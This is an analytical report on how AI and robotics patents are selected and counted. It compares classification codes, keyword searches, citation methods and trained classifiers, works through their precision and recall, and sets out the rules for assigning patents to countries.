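Denmark resembles B. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared the technical fields of each country's AI patents with those of the United States and China, using patents from 2010 to 2024. To measure the overlap between two countries, it takes the smaller of their shares in each field and adds these up. If one country has 60 percent of its patents in computing and 40 percent in wind power, and another has 90 and 10 percent, their overlap is 60 + 10 = 70 percent.

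India and Australia overlapped by close to 80 percent with both the United States and China. Denmark had the lowest overlap of any country, at 52 percent with the United States and 45 percent with China. Its AI patents were concentrated in three categories related to energy and wind:

- F03D: wind motors, including wind turbines
- F05B: an indexing scheme for details of wind motors and similar machines
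- Y02E: a tag for energy technology that reduces greenhouse gas emissions

Patents in the United States and China were mostly in the computing categories G06F, G06N and G06K.

Denmark has a large wind industry, and its companies apply AI to turbines. Stanford HAI's selection found these patents. A search restricted to G06N would find only those that an examiner had also classified under G06N, and would probably make Denmark look weaker in AI than it is. F05B and Y02E are additional-information codes, so a count by field that used only invention codes would omit two of the three categories that show what the Danish patents are about.

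The Danish figures are small, however. Stanford HAI credits Denmark with 0.32 granted AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, or about 19 patents for a population of roughly six million. With so few, one or two companies could account for much of the pattern. The comparison also measures only how the selected patents are distributed, not how many Danish AI patents a code search would miss.

### Mapping the codes with a language model

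A person can't easily read 260,000 codes to decide which ones concern AI. For its patent figures, the US *Science and Engineering Indicators* had to select codes for each of ten critical technologies named in a 2022 law, including AI and robotics.

For the 2024 edition, Roberge's team first searched for patents by keyword, but this missed a notable share of the relevant ones. Analysts then used keywords to find candidate classification codes, reviewed them, and selected more than 3,000 across the ten technologies. They checked their work by using ChatGPT to classify about 100 of the main codes, with an extra category for codes that fitted none of the technologies. Its classifications mostly matched the analysts' in clear cases and were uncertain for many of the same borderline codes.

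For the 2026 edition, the US National Science Foundation divided the ten technologies into 47 narrower topics, each with a set of keywords. The team then gave a language model the label of every CPC code and asked whether it was relevant to each topic. Roberge reports nearly 250,000 labels and about 12.2 million pairs of label and topic. (The second figure fits better with the 260,000 codes he mentions elsewhere, since 260,000 × 47 is 12.2 million.)

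The team chose Mistral24b, the cheapest model whose answers its experts found reliable. A smaller Llama model cost less but often accepted codes that were too broad. The work took nearly 150 hours of computing and about 40 hours from each of two analysts. That was much less than the earlier mapping needed, even though the number of topics had grown from ten to 47.

To check precision, analysts compared random samples of the selected codes and related patents with the topic definitions. Recall was harder to check because most topics had at most a few hundred codes, which left almost the entire scheme unselected. The team therefore tested individual patents as well, giving a model the titles and abstracts of more than 320,000 US patents from 2024 and asking about each topic separately, which took roughly 15 million further questions. When the model accepted patents that the code list had missed,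 analysts looked for codes that those patents often shared. This added few codes to most topics, but a few topics gained useful ones. Finally, the analysts reviewed the most common codes on patents that matched no topic, working down to codes with a few hundred patents.

These checks make a large omission unlikely, at least for recent American patents. They are weaker evidence for codes that are common in other countries or in older patents. The test on individual patents used a prompt similar to the one for codes, so it could have missed errors caused by a mistaken idea of what counts as AI. Roberge does not report the precision or recall of the final list, so users can't correct their totals for its errors.

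By the end, the team could classify every patent directly, and the cost of doing so was falling quickly. It still kept the code list because other researchers can apply one file to new patents themselves, whereas a list of individual patents would run to millions of entries and need constant updating. But the code list misses any AI patent that examiners didn't give a relevant code. The surgical tool with a standard neural network, for example, will still be missing if its only codes are for surgery.

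## Selecting AI patents by keyword, citation and machine learning

Searching the text of patents for keywords can find some AI patents that a list of classification codes misses, such as one for a surgical tool with a neural network. Analysts can also select patents by the scientific papers they cite, or train a model to recognise AI patents from examples. All of these methods find AI patents in fields such as medicine and vehicles, but the sets of patents they select differ widely.

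### Keywords

The simplest method is to write a list of terms, choose which parts of the patent to search, and select every patent that contains at least one term. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) searched the titles, abstracts, claims and descriptions of US patents for about 40 terms that the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had published in 2018. The terms cover symbolic systems ("natural language processing"), learning ("neural networks") and robotics ("computer vision").

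Just four terms on the keyword list ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") were enough to find the majority of the patents. Searching for "robot" also brings in patents on machines that don't use AI. Fanuc, which makes industrial robots, was among the ten largest owners of the patents found by keyword, but not among the ten largest under any of the three other methods that Hötte and colleagues tried.

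The results of a keyword search depend as much on which part of the patent is searched as on the keywords. A search of titles for "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" would miss the Transformer patent, which is titled *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*. A search of full descriptions selects too many patents, including those that only mention in passing that a device could use a neural network.

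Keyword lists also become outdated. In July 2025 Hötte and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot for terms that would identify current AI patents. The answers still centred on machine learning but added terms for hardware and for AI built into other systems. Because applicants choose their own wording, a fashionable term can also spread faster than the technology it describes.

### Citations to AI papers

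A patent that cites AI research probably builds on it. For their second method, Hötte and colleagues selected every US patent that cites at least one paper in the field "Computer Science; Artificial Intelligence", as defined by the Web of Science, a database of research papers. They took the citations from a dataset that covers both the front page and the body of each patent. The software used to create the dataset matches citations to papers with a precision of 99.5 percent and a recall of 93 percent. Those figures measure only the accuracy of the matching, and a patent can cite an AI paper but have little to do with AI.

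The citation method can't find patents that cite no research, and only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cited any. It also favours fields with close ties to universities. Pharmaceutical manufacturing accounted for 17 percent of the patents selected this way, compared with 1 percent under each of the other methods.

### Codes combined with keywords

In 2019, WIPO published the best-known method that combines classification codes with keywords. Some patents qualify by their classification code alone, some by a keyword alone, and others only if they have both. Requiring both lets an analyst use broad codes and ambiguous words that are too imprecise on their own. For example, G06T is too broad to include in full, but a G06T patent whose abstract mentions a neural network is very likely to concern AI.

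WIPO's method covers AI techniques, functions such as vision and language, and fields of application such as health. It searches titles, abstracts and claims but still relies heavily on computing codes, and 95 percent of the US patents it selects are in section G (physics). It could therefore also miss the surgical tool.

The OECD's 2025 study of emerging AI technologies and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also combine classification codes with keywords. Stanford HAI first machine-translates titles and abstracts so it can search patents from many countries with the same English terms.

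Researchers who reuse WIPO's search method sometimes keep the classification codes but drop the keywords. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) does this, and its list includes G02B 27/01, the code for head-up displays, under augmented reality. Without keywords, a search on that code can't distinguish displays that use AI from those that don't.

### The USPTO's trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples which combinations of words and citations are typical of AI patents, so nobody has to write a complete list of terms. Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020), in *Inventing AI*, built one for the USPTO, which later released the results as the AI Patent Dataset. They divided AI into eight areas: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware. For each area they took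 these steps:

1. They collected positive examples, mostly patents that several classification schemes all placed in the area. The number ranged from 82 for evolutionary computation to 2,659 for hardware.
2. They set aside patents related to the examples through families, citations or distinctive codes, since many of these might also concern AI.
3. They drew 15,000 negative examples at random from the patents that remained.
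4. They trained a neural network on the abstracts, claims and citations of both groups.
5. They ran the network on 11.7 million US patents and published applications.

A document counted as AI if any of the eight networks gave it a probability of at least 50 percent. This selected 1.26 million documents, or 10.8 percent of the total.

Selecting a document if any of the eight networks flags it makes the selection broad, but also gives each document eight chances to be wrongly selected. The knowledge processing network wrongly classified 2.8 percent of its own negative examples as positive, compared with 0.4 percent for the machine learning network.

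### How far the four methods agree

Hötte and colleagues applied all four methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The table shows how much the choice of method changes the results.

| | Keywords | Citations to AI papers | WIPO's codes and keywords | USPTO classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990–99 | 98% | 669% | 238% | 387% |
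| Growth, 2000–09 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–19 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Share from US applicants | 62% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| Share from Japanese applicants | 14% | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Share from Chinese applicants | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 67,187 patents for the keyword search, but the main results use 54,145.)

The largest of the four selections of AI patents is eleven times the size of the smallest. Depending on the method, AI made up 3 to 17 percent of US patents in 2019. Together the methods selected about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37 percent, appear in all four selections.

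That last figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. The keyword search selected only 54,145 patents, so all four methods could have agreed on at most about 7 percent of the total. A fairer measure is the share of keyword patents that all three other methods also selected, which was 19 percent. The overlap was also small between pairs of methods. In any year, the patents that both methods selected made up at most about 20 percent of those that either selected.

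Whether AI invention appears to have sped up also depends on the method. Growth in patents selected by keywords or WIPO's method was much faster in the 2010s than in the decade before, while growth in those selected by citations or the USPTO classifier slowed. Most of the differences in annual growth rates were not statistically significant, which is some reason for caution about both results. However, growth was significantly lower with the USPTO classifier than with the other methods.

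One possible reason for the split is that the keywords come from a period when machine learning dominated AI, so they track the growing use of its vocabulary. The USPTO's broader definition also includes older kinds of planning and knowledge software that were already common. Hötte and colleagues warn that the strong keyword results could partly reflect a few popular buzzwords.

The last three rows matter most for comparisons between countries. Japan's share is nearly twice as high under WIPO's method as under the citation method, although all the patents come from the same office and years. Counting robots as AI favors Japanese firms such as Fanuc and Honda, while selecting patents by citation probably favors American universities and drug companies. China's shares are low because the data are US patents from before 2020, so they are not a guide to China's AI patents as a whole.

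Some findings hold for all four selection methods. IBM owns the most patents in each selection, Microsoft and Google are also near the top, and patenting did not become steadily more concentrated in a few firms. All four selections are also consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and build on, like electricity. Later patents that cite the keyword selection are spread most evenly across technical fields, and those that cite the USPTO selection are spread least evenly.

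Hötte and colleagues suggest choosing a method by purpose and do not name a best one overall. They suggest using keywords or WIPO's method to study AI as a general-purpose technology, the USPTO classifier to study its spread into other products, and citations to study its links with research. Their data end before ChatGPT, so the methods may compare differently on recent patents.

### Checking the USPTO classifier by hand

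Someone has to read the patents to find out which method is right, because agreement between methods can't show this. Toole and colleagues drew 368 documents at random from those that had not been used as positive or negative examples. Two experienced patent examiners read each document, and a third settled disagreements. The examiners judged that 40 of the documents concerned AI.

| | Examiners: AI | Examiners: not AI |
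|---|---|---|
| Classifier: AI | 15 | 22 |
| Classifier: not AI | 25 | 306 |

The classifier selected 37 documents, of which 15 were correct, a precision of 40.5 percent. It found 15 of the 40 AI documents, a recall of 37.5 percent. Both figures are rough because there were so few documents, and the margin of error runs from about 26 to 57 percent for precision and from 24 to 53 percent for recall.

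The first two examiners disagreed about 84 of the 368 documents, and the third decided that only nine of those 84 concerned AI. Some of the classifier's errors are therefore on documents that experts also disagree about.

Toole and colleagues then tested two earlier search methods on the same documents. Their recreation of WIPO's search selected six documents, four of them correctly, for a precision of 67 percent but a recall of only 10 percent. Their recreation of the search by Cockburn and colleagues, which used titles and old US classes, selected none. These results depend on the USPTO's broad definition of AI, which the examiners applied and the earlier methods were not designed to match.

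The test also shows why accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, is a poor measure here. The classifier's accuracy was 87 percent, but a rule that labelled every document "not AI" would have scored 89 percent while finding no AI patents.

### A nearly correct total made of the wrong patents

Precision and recall together allow an analyst to correct a total. The number of correctly selected patents equals the selected count times precision. It also equals the true count times recall. Setting the two equal gives:

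true count = selected count × precision / recall

For the USPTO classifier, multiplying the 37 selected patents by the precision (0.405) and dividing by the recall (0.375) gives a true count of 40. This is only 8 percent higher than the selected count, even though the classifier wrongly included 22 of the 37, because it also missed 25 patents and the two errors nearly offset each other.

The classifier is therefore better for estimating the total number of AI patents than for identifying who owns them. The wrongly included patents may belong to different companies, fields and countries from the missing ones, so errors that cancel in the total may not cancel within each group. Suppose a classifier selects 1,000 patents from each of two countries. Its precision is 50 percent and its recall 40 percent in country A, while its precision is 40 percent and its recall 50 percent in country B. Country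 A then has 1,250 AI patents and country B has 800.

### A newer classifier with much higher scores

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a newer kind of classifier on the USPTO's examples. They adapted PatentSBERTa, an existing language model trained on patent text, to recognise each of the eight areas from abstracts and claims. They report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall, compared with the USPTO's 40.5 and 37.5 percent.

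The comparison is misleading because the two tests used different kinds of documents. Fang and colleagues tested the classifier on a held-out fifth of their positive and negative examples, which are mostly easy cases. The positive examples are patents that several classification schemes agree on, while the negative examples come from a pool that excludes the patents most closely related to the positive ones. The USPTO's 368 documents were not filtered this way, so they included the borderline patents that even examiners disagreed about.

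The USPTO classifier also does well on easy cases. Across its eight areas, it recognised 7,710 of 8,462 positive examples (91.1 percent) and wrongly accepted 978 of 120,000 negative ones (0.8 percent). The newer classifier's rates are 91.3 and 0.7 percent. This suggests that much of the gap between 40 and 97 percent comes from the choice of test documents. It doesn't show that the two classifiers are equally good, because the USPTO classifier was trained on these same examples.

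Fang and colleagues offer better evidence for their classifier elsewhere in the paper. They treated the patents that both classifiers selected as a reliable core of AI. Patents that only the newer classifier selected were more closely linked to this core by citations than those that only the older one selected, and in nearly every area their vocabulary was more similar to it. The similar vocabulary is weak support because the newer classifier selects patents by their text, but it doesn't use citations, so the citation links are more persuasive. Having examiners read a random sample would still be the best test, and would allow a direct comparison with the USPTO's figures.

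Those figures are also out of date. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, replaced the USPTO's original representation of text with a language model trained on patents. They also added training examples close to the boundary between AI and other technology, which should help with the cases that were difficult for the original classifier. They report substantially better performance. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, by other researchers, documents substantial limitations in widely used methods and proposes using CPC codes to correct the labels on training examples.

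### Precision depends on how common AI is

Even a perfectly fair test would not give a precision figure that applies to every set of patents. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of non-AI patents it wrongly selects. When AI patents are rare, there are more non-AI patents for each AI patent, so these errors make up more of the selection.

To estimate precision for a new set of patents, an analyst needs the classifier's false positive rate. Calculating that rate from precision and recall requires knowing what share of the original test documents concerned AI. Suppose the share was half for the newer classifier. A precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent would then imply a false positive rate of 2.8 percent. Among 10,000 patents of which 500 concern AI, the classifier would correctly select 456 and wrongly select 268 of the other 9,500. Only 456 of the 724 selected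 patents would concern AI, a precision of 63 percent.

The test set was less balanced than that, with 492 positives among 2,465 documents, or 20 percent. The results for each area add up to 449 correct selections and 14 wrong ones, so the false positive rate was 14 out of 1,973 negatives, or 0.7 percent. Among the same 10,000 patents, the classifier would wrongly select only 67, and 456 of its 523 selections would be correct, a precision of 87 percent.

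| Share of patents that concern AI | Precision, using the actual test mix | Precision, if half the test documents had been AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 89% |
| 5% | 87% | 63% |
| 1% | 57% | 25% |

The middle column is probably still too favourable. The rate of 0.7 percent is an average for classifiers that each look for one area of AI, but Fang and colleagues count a patent as AI if any of seven classifiers selects it (they dropped evolutionary computation for lack of examples). If no two classifiers wrongly selected the same patent, the combined false positive rate would be about 5 percent, and precision in the example above would fall to roughly half. This estimate rests on only 14 errors, and real patents include more borderline cases than the test did.

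Correcting a patent count with the wrong precision can make it less accurate. In the example with 500 real AI patents, the classifier selects 523, which is 23 too many. An analyst who applies the published figures would calculate 523 × 0.970 / 0.913 and get 556, increasing the error to 56.

The same effect can distort a trend. According to Fang and colleagues, AI's share of the patents granted by China's patent office rose from 3 percent in 2014 to about 20 percent in 2023. With a constant false positive rate of 0.7 percent, nearly a quarter of the patents selected in 2014 would not be AI patents, compared with about 3 percent in 2023. The early counts would be inflated by a larger proportion, so the data would understate how fast AI patenting grew. In a comparison between countries, the counts would be most inflated for those where AI makes up a small share of patents.

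### Translation and national drafting habits

Keyword searches are also hard to compare across countries because patents are written in different languages. A search in English finds a Chinese or Japanese patent only if the translation uses the expected term. For example, the Chinese term for "deep learning" begins with a word that can also mean "depth". If translation software produces "depth learning", a search for "deep learning" misses the patent. Translation can also create false matches by turning an ordinary technical word into one of the search keywords.

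Missed matches lower recall for some countries but not others, which distorts comparisons between countries just as gaps in a code list do. Better translation could also produce a false rise in AI patent counts if the database uses it for new patents but keeps the old translations of earlier ones.

Drafting habits have a similar effect even when the translation is perfect. One applicant may put "neural network" in the title, while another calls the same invention an "information processing device" and mentions the neural network only in the description. If most applicants in a country follow the second habit, a search of titles and abstracts will undercount that country's AI patents. Searching full descriptions would help, but PATSTAT contains only titles and abstracts. Adding full text for American patents alone would inflate the American count relative to other countries.

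A trained classifier depends less on any single term, but it still learns how patents in one country tend to describe AI. Fang and colleagues trained theirs on American patents and applied it to the English abstracts and claims in Chinese records. They found that the Chinese patents it selected were more closely linked to American AI patents, by both citations and vocabulary, than the Chinese patents it rejected. This is good evidence that the classifier works to some degree on Chinese patents, but it doesn't establish precision or recall for China, because a selection with many errors could still resemble American AI patents more than the rejected patents do.

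Analysts can use patent families to estimate how much recall a search loses to translation and drafting. When a company files for the same invention in China and the United States, an analyst can run the same search on the translated Chinese abstract and on the American one. If the search finds 90 percent of the AI inventions from the American abstracts but only 70 percent from the Chinese ones, the difference is a rough estimate of the loss. The estimate is likely to be too low for Chinese patents in general, because companies that file abroad may draft their applications with foreign readers in mind.

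## Selecting robotics patents and separating robots that use AI

Robots have their own subclass in the classification, B25J, but it includes some tools that few people would call robots and leaves out many surgical robots, drones and self-driving cars. Counting robots that use AI is even harder, because the analyst must decide both whether a machine is a robot and whether it uses AI.

### The robot codes

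B25J covers manipulators, devices with a gripper or tool that an operator or program can move and turn from a distance. Most are industrial robots, according to the USPTO's *Manipulators; Chambers Provided with Manipulation Devices* (2025). The table lists the main robot codes.

| Code | What it covers | Treatment in a robot count |
|---|---|---|
| B25J | Manipulators | Include, except 1/00 (hand-held tools such as shelf-reachers) and 21/00 (glove boxes) |
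| B25J 9/16 | Control of manipulators | Use alone to count inventions in robot control |
| Y10S 901 | Robots under the former US scheme | Use only for older US patents |
| A61B 34/70 | Surgical manipulators | Add for a wide definition |
| B62D 57/032 | Walking robots, including most two-armed humanoids | Add for a wide definition |
| G05D 1/00 | Control of a vehicle's position or course | Add for a wide definition |
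| B64U (formerly B64C 2201) | Drones | Add for a wide definition |

Three subgroups of B25J 9/16 help identify robots that use AI: 9/161 (control hardware, including neural networks), 9/163 (learning and adaptive control) and 9/1697 (control by vision). They are only a rough guide, since 9/161 also covers ordinary processors and 9/163 includes controllers that follow fixed if-then rules. The subgroups also exist only in the CPC, so they can't be used to identify AI in Chinese utility models, which have only IPC codes.

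The choice of scheme also changes the total. Patent Classification Explorer's *Program-controlled manipulators* gives 288,138 applications under the IPC's version of B25J from 2013 to 2023. The same site's page on *Chambers provided with manipulation devices* gives 199,981 under the CPC's version, so the IPC total is 44 percent higher. In the wider class B25, which includes hand tools, the leading applicant is the State Grid Corporation of China under the IPC but Fanuc under the CPC. China's utility models probably explain part of the difference.

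Y10S 901 comes from a collection in the former US classification scheme. The USPTO's *Class 901, Robots* (2000) requires a robot to be reprogrammable for different tasks, which excludes a machine tool that can perform only a fixed set of tasks. But the collection also includes gears, joints and grippers, some from patents that never mention robots. The USPTO also warned that the collection was not exhaustive.

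The EPO and USPTO's *Guide to the CPC* bars classifiers from assigning Y10S codes themselves, but *Y10S901/14*, an online patent listing, shows such a code on a US patent from May 2018. Anyone using these codes to measure a trend should first check how often they appear each year.

Counting vehicles, drones and surgical machines as robots can change which country leads in robotics patents. Suppose country A has 900 patents on manipulators and 300 on these other machines, while country B has 600 and 900. Country A leads by 50 percent if only manipulators count as robots, but country B leads by 25 percent if all these machines count.

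In *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, D'Alessandro (2025) used a wide definition. He trained one classifier to find patents on learning and symbolic systems, and another for "robotics and autonomous systems". The robotics patents came from computing, machinery and vehicle manufacturing. His company rankings include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, but also Toyota, Ford and the self-driving car companies Waymo and Zoox.

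### Three groups of patents

Most research treats robotics as a single technology. Guidetti and colleagues instead separated traditional robots, which follow programmed rules, from "AI-enhanced" robots, which use AI to learn, perceive or adapt. They put other AI inventions in a third group, "core AI". They built the three groups as follows:

1. They took patent families from PATSTAT for 1980 to 2019 and dated them by application year. They left 2019 out of the analysis because its records were incomplete.
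2. They selected core AI using CPC codes from the lists by WIPO and the UK's Intellectual Property Office.
3. They searched for robots using B25J and four phrases in titles and abstracts: "industrial robot" (25,326 families), "service robot" (6,179), "social robot" (117) and "robot system" (59,268).
4. Among these robots, they searched for the terms "cognitive system" and "control theory".
5. They used a program to scan each sentence of the robots' titles and abstracts for a much longer list of AI terms. A single match was enough to mark a robot as AI-enhanced.

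The final data contain 257,680 core AI families, 50,733 traditional robot families and 7,626 AI-enhanced robot families. AI-enhanced robots make up 13 percent of the robot families.

The core AI group includes codes for drones, vehicle control and driver assistance such as lane keeping, so a self-driving car can count as core AI but not as a robot. Because the group also includes B25J 9/161, a robot arm with a neural network could belong to either core AI or AI-enhanced robots. The three groups are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but Guidetti and colleagues don't explain where they put such patents.

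### When AI-enhanced robots took off

Patents on traditional robots grew gradually over the whole period. Patents on AI-enhanced robots remained rare until about 2010 and then rose steeply. New robot patent families of both kinds increased from fewer than 2,000 in 2015 to nearly 6,000 in 2018.

Guidetti and colleagues also tested for structural breaks, years when a trend changes abruptly. They conclude that AI-enhanced robots followed the pattern of core AI, with breaks mostly around 2010 and 2011, while traditional robots had much earlier breaks in several fields, such as mechanical engineering in 1991.

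However, the paper's table of break years lists those early breaks under core AI. If the table is right, the trend for AI-enhanced robots changed at about the same time as the trend for traditional robots, which would undermine the conclusion. The column headings may be in the wrong order, since the text is consistent with a different one. But the results by country also raise doubts, because AI-enhanced and traditional robots both have breaks in 2011 and 2015 in the United States and China. The evidence for a steep rise after 2010 is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rise followed AI more closely than robotics in general.

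### What the AI keywords let in

The term "control theory" is a poor test for AI because engineers have long used control theory in ordinary industrial robots. It is the mathematics of making a system behave as intended, for example by measuring the position of a robot's arm and correcting its motors. "Cognitive system" is closer to AI, but it could also match a robot that helps patients with brain injuries.

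Guidetti and colleagues chose these two terms to limit false matches, but the longer list is much less strict. It includes "intelligent", "smart", "cloud", "prediction" and "virtual reality". "Bagging", a way of combining machine learning models, is also on the list and could match a robot that puts potatoes into bags. "Learning" could match a robot arm that only records the movements a worker guides it through.

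Terms about learning and intelligence accounted for the largest share of matches, but these include "intelligent" as well as "neural network", and the paper doesn't report how many robots qualified through vague words alone. It also doesn't report a manual check of a sample, so there is no estimate of precision or recall.

### What the search leaves out

An abstract may describe a "manipulator" or an "articulated arm" without using the word "robot". The search phrases seem to have excluded many such patents. Patent Classification Explorer counts 5,886 applications under CPC subclass B25J in 2013, whereas Guidetti and colleagues found fewer than 2,000 robot families in 2015. Families often contain several applications, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

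The search will also wrongly count a robot as traditional if the neural network that guides it appears only in the patent's full description.

### New technology or new vocabulary?

Terms such as "cloud", "big data" and "Internet of Things" became much more common around the time that counts of AI-enhanced robots began to rise quickly. A robot that sent its data to "a remote server" in 2005 would count as traditional, while a similar one that sent its data to "the cloud" in 2015 would count as AI-enhanced.

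Vague keywords could greatly exaggerate the growth in patents for robots that use AI. Suppose companies patent 1,000 robots in 2008, of which 50 use AI and another 20 don't but match a vague keyword. In 2018 they again patent 1,000, of which 100 use AI and another 200 don't but match a vague keyword. The count rises from 70 to 300, more than fourfold, although the number of robots that use AI has only doubled.

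This could also affect comparisons between countries. The Chinese word *zhineng*, translated as "intelligent" or "smart", is common in the names of ordinary products, including smartphones. If Chinese robot patents used it more often while AI was growing, the two series would rise together even if few of the robots used AI.

Guidetti and colleagues concluded that AI and AI-enhanced robots developed more closely together in China than in the United States. They tested for cointegration, which checks whether two series share a long-run trend, and found a shared trend in China but not in the United States, whether they sorted patents by office or by applicant. Each series has only 39 annual figures, and very few AI-enhanced robots were patented for most of that time, so false matches in the final years could strongly influence the result.

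Some of the growth is probably real. D'Alessandro, whose classifiers don't rely on a single keyword, also found a sharp rise in AI patents. But he dates the rise to after 2012, when deep learning began to spread, and found it was stronger for learning systems than for robotics.

Analysts could test the effect of vocabulary by repeating the count without words such as "smart" and "cloud". They could also check whether the robot patents that qualify have AI classification codes, or have experts compare the share of false matches in random samples from 2008 and 2018.

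### Wider measures of automation

Some economists count patents on automation in general, whether or not they involve robots or AI. In *Benign Effects of Automation*, Mann and Püttmann (2021) sorted all US patents granted from 1976 to 2014 into automation and non-automation patents. They classified 560 patents by hand and used these to sort all 5 million, according to their summary for VoxEU, an economics website. They defined an automation patent as one for a device that completes a task reasonably well without human intervention.

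The definition is very broad. New Equipment Digest, a trade publication, reports that it includes automated taco machines but not hand-held scanners. In a 2017 draft, Mann and Püttmann found that automation's share of US patents rose from 25 to 67 percent over the period. Because the category covers so many patents, it is a poor measure of robotics in particular.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, describes a study of European patents that counted a patent as automation only if the relevant keywords appeared often enough. This rule is stricter than accepting a single match and, according to the review, more transparent than Mann and Püttmann's trained classifier.

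Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, looked for automation patents only within machinery. They identified classification codes whose patents often use automation terms and counted the patents with those codes. This method can include a patent for an automated machine even if its abstract never mentions automation. An earlier version of the paper, by Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2022), describes the measure as broader than robots but stricter than Mann and Püttmann's.

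Their results give some evidence that the measure works. When the wages of low-skilled workers rose by 1 percent in the industries that buy the machines, companies produced 2 to 5 percent more automation inventions, while other machinery inventions did not increase. Higher wages make machines that replace workers more valuable, so one would expect this result if the selected patents are for such machines. If the selection were mostly noise, the two groups should have responded similarly.

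### Inventing robots and installing them

Many studies of robots use figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, on how many industrial robots companies have installed, instead of patents. These figures measure adoption, not invention. If a Spanish car factory installs 500 robots that Fanuc developed in Japan, Spain's robot count rises by 500, even though the factory may have invented nothing. Fanuc's patents would count towards Japan if the analyst assigns them by the applicant's location.

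The number of installed robots is also a poor measure of the number of inventions behind them, because one patented joint could be in 100,000 robots while another patent might never lead to a product. The federation's definition covers reprogrammable industrial manipulators that move along at least three axes, so it leaves out drones and self-driving cars. Guidetti and colleagues point out that installation figures don't separate robots that use AI from those that don't.

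Researchers have often measured AI by patents and robotics by installations. When they compare the two, they can mistake the delay between inventing a machine and using it for a difference between the technologies. Counting patents for both avoids this problem.

Installation figures are usually better than patent counts for studying jobs, because robots affect workers in the places that use them. Mann and Püttmann tried to approximate use by matching patents to the industries likely to adopt them. They acknowledge that this matching is imprecise and depends on assumptions about how companies use the inventions, and they see their measure as a complement to data on robot investment.

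## Assigning each patent to a country: filing authority, applicant location or inventor location

Once analysts have selected the AI and robotics patents, they still have to decide which country each one belongs to. Analysts use three main rules, which give different answers for the Transformer:

| Rule | Country used | What it measures | The Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing authority | Country of the patent office | Where the owner wants protection | United States, Japan, Brazil and others |
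| Applicant location | Country where the owner is registered | Who owns the invention | United States |
| Inventor location | Country where the inventors live | Where people did the research | Seven-eighths United States, one-eighth Canada |

Inventor location is usually the best guide to where research happens. It depends on residence, so a patent by a Chinese citizen who lives in California counts towards the United States. It can be slightly wrong, for example when an engineer lives in France and commutes to a laboratory in Geneva.

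For many patents, all three rules assign the same country. They differ most for patents owned by multinational companies. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) linked AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 to company records and found that multinationals made up 23 percent of the firms but held 56 percent of the patents.

Every patent number begins with a two-letter code, such as US or JP. WIPO's *Counting Patent Data* explains that this code stands for the place of filing or publication, which may differ from the invention's country of origin. In one of its examples, an invention first filed in Japan as JP2015122335A later became the American patent US9802691B2. An analyst who sorted patents by these codes would count that invention as American.

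### The rules behind the main series

Several widely used series assign patents by office, but they choose the office differently.

CSET assigns each patent to the office where the applicant first filed, so an invention filed at the EPO and then in China counts only towards the EPO, according to Our World in Data's notes on the series. The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation, *Country AI Activity Metrics*, covers more than 360,000 AI patent families from 52 offices. It includes a warning that the figures show where people file patents and can't show how many patents Americans own. About half of the applications filed in the United States come from overseas.

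The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker*, a tool based on the same data, describes first filing in the United States as "generally considered a good proxy" for American ownership. Many overseas applicants file at home before they file in the United States, so their inventions count towards their home countries. The proxy fails for companies that file abroad first.

Assigning patents by country of first filing also requires a record of that filing. A database without Google's provisional application could treat the international application as the first filing in the Transformer patent family, and an international application doesn't belong to any one country.

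Stanford HAI assigns each patent family to the office that published the earliest recorded grant. South Korea's top rank for AI patents per person in its report is therefore based on inventions that the Korean office was the first to patent, whoever owns them. The same applies to Denmark's wind patents.

This rule makes the result depend on how fast each patent office grants patents. Suppose companies file the same 1,000 inventions in countries A and B every year. If A's office takes two years to grant a patent and B's takes three, all 1,000 count towards A. If B's office then cuts its time to 18 months, new inventions start counting towards B, even though the research and the companies haven't changed.

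Guidetti and colleagues assign each patent family to the filing office of the member that later patents cite most often. If citation counts are missing, they choose the member that cites the largest number of earlier patents. They also produce figures by applicant location.

The US *Science and Engineering Indicators* use inventor location for their international counts. Roberge describes how his team splits patents between countries and estimates the location when the record doesn't give one.

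### Five inventions under four rules

The table applies four of these rules to five imaginary inventions. "EPO" appears as a separate entry because the office covers many countries.

| Invention | First filing | Earliest grant | Applicant | Inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean firm with Korean inventors; first filed and first granted in the US | US | US | South Korea | South Korea |
| US firm with Beijing inventors; first filed in China, first granted in the US | China | US | US | China |
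| Chinese university with Chinese inventors; filed only in China | China | China | China | China |
| Cayman-registered firm with Hangzhou inventors; first filed and first granted in China | China | China | Cayman Islands | China |
| German firm with half its inventors in Germany and half in the US; first filed at the EPO, first granted in the US | EPO | US | Germany | Half Germany, half US |
| **US total** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **0.5** |
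| **China total** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **3** |

The four assignment rules measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. The United States leads China by 3 to 2 under the earliest-grant rule, and the two countries tie under the applicant rule. China leads by 3 to 1 under first filing and by 3 to 0.5 under inventor location.

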